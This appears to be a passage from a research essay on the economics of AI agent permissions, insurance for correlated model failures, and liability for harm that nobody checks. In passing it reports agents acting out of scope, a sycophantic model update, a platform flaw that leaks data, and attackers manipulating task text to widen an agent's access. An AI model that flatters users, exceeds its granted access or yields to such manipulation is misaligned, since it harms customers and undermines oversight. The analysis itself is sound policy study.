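Security concerns also slow or stall agent projects. The access-management company Apono found that 98% of cybersecurity leaders say such concerns have slowed agent projects, added reviews or reduced the projects' scope, according to 24x7. The 98% figure does not distinguish a firm that added one review step from one that halved its agent's permissions. In EMA's survey, security risk was a major factor in 48.5% of stalled pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents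 Act Out of Scope*.

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 31% of agent pilots had been paused, discontinued or abandoned. According to TechInformed, however, 31% is the share of respondents who gave one of those answers when EMA asked what happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production. The figure therefore doesn't show how many pilots failed.

As individual users gain experience, they give agents more freedom. Newer users of Anthropic's coding agent automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose above 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching it. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

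This is what a sensible user would do after learning that the agent rarely makes common mistakes, but users could also do it because they are bored with approval prompts. Users also learn little about rare disasters from experience. On customers' own agents, humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest, although more can go wrong in a complex task.

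In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners said their decisions depend on the task, its risk, the environment in which the agent works and whether they can undo its actions. A formal estimate would include much the same factors, but fatigue and time pressure also influenced the practitioners' decisions.

Differences between sectors offer little evidence that firms price the risk carefully. If they did, the firms with the most to lose should restrict their agents most, but Teleport reports only each sector's incidents, not how much access its agents have. Its samples are also small, averaging about 29 organizations per sector. It puts the incident rate in healthcare and biotechnology at 55%, whereas Gravitee reports about nine in ten for healthcare, a larger gap than those between most sectors.

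Few of these sources put a dollar figure on the risk. According to Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention, organizations spend about 6% of their security budgets on risk from AI agents, and 10% of organizations don't track this spending separately. At that rate, a firm with a $2 million security budget would spend $120,000. That could be far too much for an agent that summarizes manuals or far too little for one that pays invoices, and the percentage doesn't show whether firms compared their spending with an expected loss.

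A comparison also needs an estimate of the agent's value, and many firms lack one. Only 39% of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work. Managers also may not have agreed on how much risk to take. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, 31% felt fully aligned with their board and senior management on acceptable AI risk.

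### Why access stays broad

One explanation is that firms are knowingly taking a risk to get more value from their agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are valuable because they can work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. Firms may also fear falling behind their competitors.

A firm that deliberately gives an agent extra access should know that it has done so. Many of Teleport's respondents may have made this choice, since they said openly that their AI had more access than a person would. But at least 61% of respondents in EMA's survey gave new agents more than least privilege and were still confident that their agents had no excess access, so a deliberate choice does not explain their answers.

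Inherited accounts explain those answers better. In the Aembit survey, 43% of organizations ran agents through shared service accounts and 31% through employees' accounts. Only 18% based an agent's access on permissions set for the agent itself, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026). EMA found that just 3% of firms let agents share or inherit credentials, but it asked about identity rules, and 32% of firms required separate identities but did not enforce the rule consistently. Even an agent with its own identity can start with a copy of its creator's permissions.

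One of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied copies the permissions of the employee using it, so employees cannot use it to open files they are not allowed to see. However, the agent also gets all the access that the employee has but never uses.

Poor tools may also be to blame. Companies settled for giving people access by job role because nobody could change a person's permissions for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). An agent's task arrives as text, so software could work out the permissions for each one. *Authorization Architectures* warns that an attacker might manipulate the text to obtain broader access. It also says that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such tools, and that a good test would measure wrongly refused requests and the burden on users. Without those measurements, a firm can't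 tell how much extra work a tool would create.

Better tools might not be enough, however. A GitHub workflow's needs are easier to work out than an agent's because it runs much the same steps each time, yet almost all the workflows studied had more privileges than they needed. This suggests developers often don't try to limit privileges to what is needed.

In many firms, nobody may have decided what access agents should have. In the Token Security survey, 82% of organizations had discovered unknown agents within the past year. Okta found that 52% of office workers had used AI tools without approval. Most who did so said it was easier to use their own accounts, and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. Responsibility is often unclear even for approved agents. In the Aembit survey, 28% of respondents said security teams were in charge of agents' identity and access, 21% said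 developers, and 19% said IT. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises on agent governance, found that only 21% of 3,235 business and technology leaders had a mature system for governing agents.

The surveys cannot show how much each explanation contributes, and one firm may have agents of every kind. How to change a firm's behavior depends on the explanation. A firm that deliberately accepted the risk of broad access might restrict its agent if its insurance premium rose with the agent's permissions. A firm whose agents use employees' accounts would first have to pay to set up separate ones, which an insurer could require before offering cover. Neither measure would affect an agent that an employee connected to the company's email without telling anyone, because the firm would not know to declare it.

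## Losses that private prices leave out

Even a firm that knew about every agent it ran and carefully priced the risk of each could leave out two large costs. One fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of firms at once, and insurers are reluctant to cover such losses. Some harm also falls on people who never receive compensation, so the firm doesn't pay for it.

### One fault, thousands of claims

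Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault in one of those models can spread quickly to the agents built on it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many people found the new version sycophantic. Agents can also share a fault in their platform. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could leak customer data from any agent on it. Losses that hit many firms from one cause are called correlated losses.

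Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 per firm. If the losses are independent, about 100 firms suffer one in a typical year, and the total stays below $12.5 million in 99 years out of 100. An insurer that charged each firm $1,300 would collect $13 million a year and almost always have enough. But if all the losses come from one fault, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which is 77 years of premiums. Signing up another 10,000 firms wouldn't help, because the possible loss would double along with the premiums.

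Xu and colleagues express this as a formula. Let q be the yearly chance of a common failure, F the average claim per customer when it happens, and G the average claim in other years. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(F − G)²

This limit does not depend on the number of customers, so adding more cannot reduce the variance below it. In the example, with G at zero, the standard deviation stays at about $9,950 per customer, compared with about $100 for 10,000 independent losses.

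This makes the insurance hard to sell. Xu and colleagues' premium formula, which adds 30% of CVaR95 to 1.05 times the expected loss, gives about $1,400 per firm for independent losses and $7,050 for a common failure. A firm that counts 10% of its own CVaR95 as a cost would pay at most $3,000. These figures depend on the weights, but Leung and colleagues also conclude that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the largest possible loss. None of the products they studied covers such a loss across insurers' clients.

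Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Ten thousand claims of $40,000 would also total $400 million, but the total could go higher because a policy limit caps what an insurer pays one customer, not how many customers claim. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could survive catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, so a $1 billion failure might be manageable if insurers knew how much of it they had covered. Nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same suppliers.

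The example also exaggerates the danger, because the firms would not all use the same model. If the three developers had equal shares, a fault at one would affect about 27% of deployments, or perhaps fewer if it were limited to one version of its model. Most application developers also keep a backup with another supplier. A backup can restart an agent after an outage, but it can't reverse payments that a faulty model has already made. Chubb's *AI Risk Manager Guide* warns that greater reliance on vendors may make losses more correlated.

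### Who would pay for a common failure

The main proposals would each leave the deploying firm with a different part of the loss.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the deploying firm still bears |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude failures of the model supplier | No insurer | The whole loss, less anything the vendor pays |
| Mutual insurer owned by model developers | The developers together | Whatever the developers do not owe it |
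| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, through an insurer | The deductible, losses above the limit, and any failure its policy excludes |
| Public backstop | Insurers, then the industry, then the government | The deductible, losses above the limit, and events outside the legal definition |

Insurers already rely on exclusions and low limits. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause widespread incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that a firm's largest loss scenario may therefore be its least covered. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the supplier's model alone to tell whether the model or the firm's own setup failed.

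A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. US nuclear operators have one, and Trout and colleagues propose another for the leading AI developers, who would insure each other and pay for shared safety research. This mutual would do little for a firm that deploys an agent under a contract limiting the developer's liability to a year's fees.

Deploying firms could also form their own pool, which Leung and colleagues consider plausible in sectors where firms use AI in similar ways. But if all the members use the same model, the pool has the same problem as an insurer. A pool that collected $1,000 a year from each of 10,000 members would take a century to save $1 billion. It would work better for routine losses, with outside insurance covering the rare ones.

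Investors in a catastrophe bond put money in a trust and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. These bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Leung and colleagues say nobody has agreed on a trigger for AI bonds that matches insured losses. For instance, a bond that paid after a 12-hour outage would pay nothing if the model stayed online and approved bad invoices all day. The insurer would then have to pay its customers' claims without money from the bond, so it would have reason to exclude such failures from its policies.

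The usual model for a public backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop for losses above that. If AI had the same layers, insurers and the AI industry would each pay about $500 million of a $1 billion loss, and the government would pay nothing.

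CSIS recommends preparing such a law but waiting for loss data before setting its terms. It also warns that an AI catastrophe is harder to define than a reactor accident. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. If the law left the definition vague, firms could spend years in court before being paid. The drug company Merck was in dispute with its insurers until January 2024 over $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack.

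A backstop that charged firms nothing could also make them less careful. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US terrorism insurance program, which they call a straight subsidy, has had this effect.

Until one of these schemes exists, a firm should assume it will bear its own losses from a failure that affects many firms at once. Suing the supplier may not recover much. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in 2025. Split among 10,000 customers, that would be $30,000 each, even if their contracts let them claim in full.

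### Harm that costs the firm nothing

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) examines faulty work whose cost falls partly on others. In its model, a firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person, and checks the result when checking costs less than a set budget. Checking costs more when wages are high or mistakes take a long time to appear, and less when the checker is experienced. Some tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm will still automate them if a failure would cost it less than checking would.

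The model measures the resulting unverified harm as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

Here L is the amount of work agents do, and s is the share of that work that people can afford to check reliably. Alignment, τ, is how closely the agents' work matches what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. If agents do 200,000 tasks, people can check 60% of them and τ is 0.98, then X is 0.02 × 0.4 × 200,000, or 1,600 tasks' worth of faulty work that nobody catches.

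X is an amount of work, so it can't be compared directly with a premium or a saving. Pricing the harm to others also requires the average damage from a faulty task and the share of that damage that falls on outsiders, neither of which is in the formula.

The share of the harm that falls on firms determines whether they deploy agents too much. Suppose a review costs $2 and prevents $5 of expected harm, of which $1 would fall on the firm and $4 on its customers. The firm skips the review because it saves $2 and loses only $1, although the firm and its customers together are $3 worse off. If the firm had to pay for more than a quarter of its customers' harm, it would do the review. Catalini and colleagues therefore favor liability rules that make firms pay for the damage they cause.

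Liability has less effect on a firm that could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm has an expected cost of $500,000, but a firm with only $2 million to lose would expect to lose only $20,000.

Catalini and colleagues also propose capping X. If X may not exceed a limit M, then agents may do at most

M / ((1 − τ)(1 − s))

units of work. With τ at 0.98 and a limit of 800 faulty tasks, a firm that can check 60% of its agents' work could give them 100,000 tasks. If it could check 80%, it could give them 200,000. A firm that invests in checking could therefore use its agents more.

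Organizations can raise s by having another AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that the checker may share the agent's blind spots, so the measured share of verified work rises while alignment gets worse. They assume this effect is large but do not measure it. AI review can still be much better than human review, as it was in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. But if the agent and its reviewer run on the same model, one fault could disable both, which would make correlated losses worse.

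The model also predicts that alignment will fall if agents' abilities outgrow people's capacity to check them. The available evidence is more encouraging. The insurer AIUC estimates that reported incidents of misuse and harmful output roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while AI usage grew about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents roughly quadrupled and usage grew about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. In the model's terms, X can rise even while (1 − τ)(1 − s) falls. AIUC's figures come from noisy public data on AI of all kinds and don't show who bore the losses.

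### When firms restrict too much

A firm can also hold back an agent that would be worth using. Lack of insurance is one reason, partly because, as CSIS notes, customers often refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. Suppose an agent would earn one of the 10,000 firms $2,500 a year before accounting for the risk of a common failure. Without insurance, the firm counts that risk as a $3,000 cost and doesn't use the agent. If it could buy cover for $1,400, it would use the agent and come out $1,100 ahead.

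Unclear law can have the same effect, since a cautious firm may prepare for the worst ruling a court could plausibly make. Fear of blame can also have this effect, because a manager who approves an agent may be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for years of small savings.

Firms also tend to ignore benefits that go to their customers. The online shop in the earlier example keeps reviewing about 40,000 large refunds a year because dropping those reviews would leave it $200,000 worse off. If customers valued getting those refunds faster at more than $5 each on average, giving the agent full freedom would be better for the shop and its customers combined. The shop would still keep the reviews unless it could recover enough of that value through higher prices or more sales.

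In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. Such surveys show that firms hold back, but not whether they hold back too much, since many of them may have been right to slow down.

AIUC, which sells AI insurance, estimates that about $200 billion of US economic output over a decade depends on what insurers do. It started with an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI would raise US output by 5.4%, or about $2 trillion, over ten years, then scaled that gain using the IMF's score for how well prepared the country is for AI. Lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.71 removed $154 billion, and raising it to 0.79 added $51 billion, so the two cases differ by about $200 billion. AIUC chose those changes itself, so the estimate illustrates what insurance might be worth but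 isn't evidence that firms are too cautious.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The shop gave its agent too much freedom when others bore most of the losses. It might also have restricted the agent too much when it bore every loss itself, by refusing a freedom that its customers valued more than it cost. To tell which error is larger, researchers need to know how much uncompensated harm outsiders bear and how much value customers lose when firms restrict their agents, but the surveys in the previous section measured neither.

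An incident database could help measure the losses that private prices leave out. CSIS recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, host one, with voluntary anonymous reports of ordinary incidents and mandatory reports of severe ones. Each report should give the total loss and how much of it the firm paid. The database would also need figures on how much firms use agents.

Incident reports don't show the value of work that agents never did. A firm could measure this value by giving its agent an extra permission for a random half of its customers, then comparing the benefits and losses for everyone affected. Such a trial would work better for assessing small refunds than rare disasters, which might not occur during the trial.

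Changes in law and insurance allow a broader test. Suppose a new rule makes firms pay for more of the harm they cause, and they respond by withdrawing permissions from their agents. If the reduction in harm to outsiders is worth more than the value that firms and customers lose, the firms had been giving their agents too much freedom. If it is worth less, the rule has made them too cautious. Researchers could make a similar comparison as insurers add AI exclusions to their policies, since the exclusions will take effect at different firms on different renewal dates.

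A Connecticut pilot will test whether unclear law is holding firms back from using AI. From July 2027, the state may license up to five organizations to verify AI systems, and that verification will carry defined weight as evidence in lawsuits. If firms with verified systems expand their use of AI without causing more harm, legal uncertainty was probably part of what held them back. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot, but because participation is voluntary, it will need to compare participating firms with others that were equally careful beforehand.
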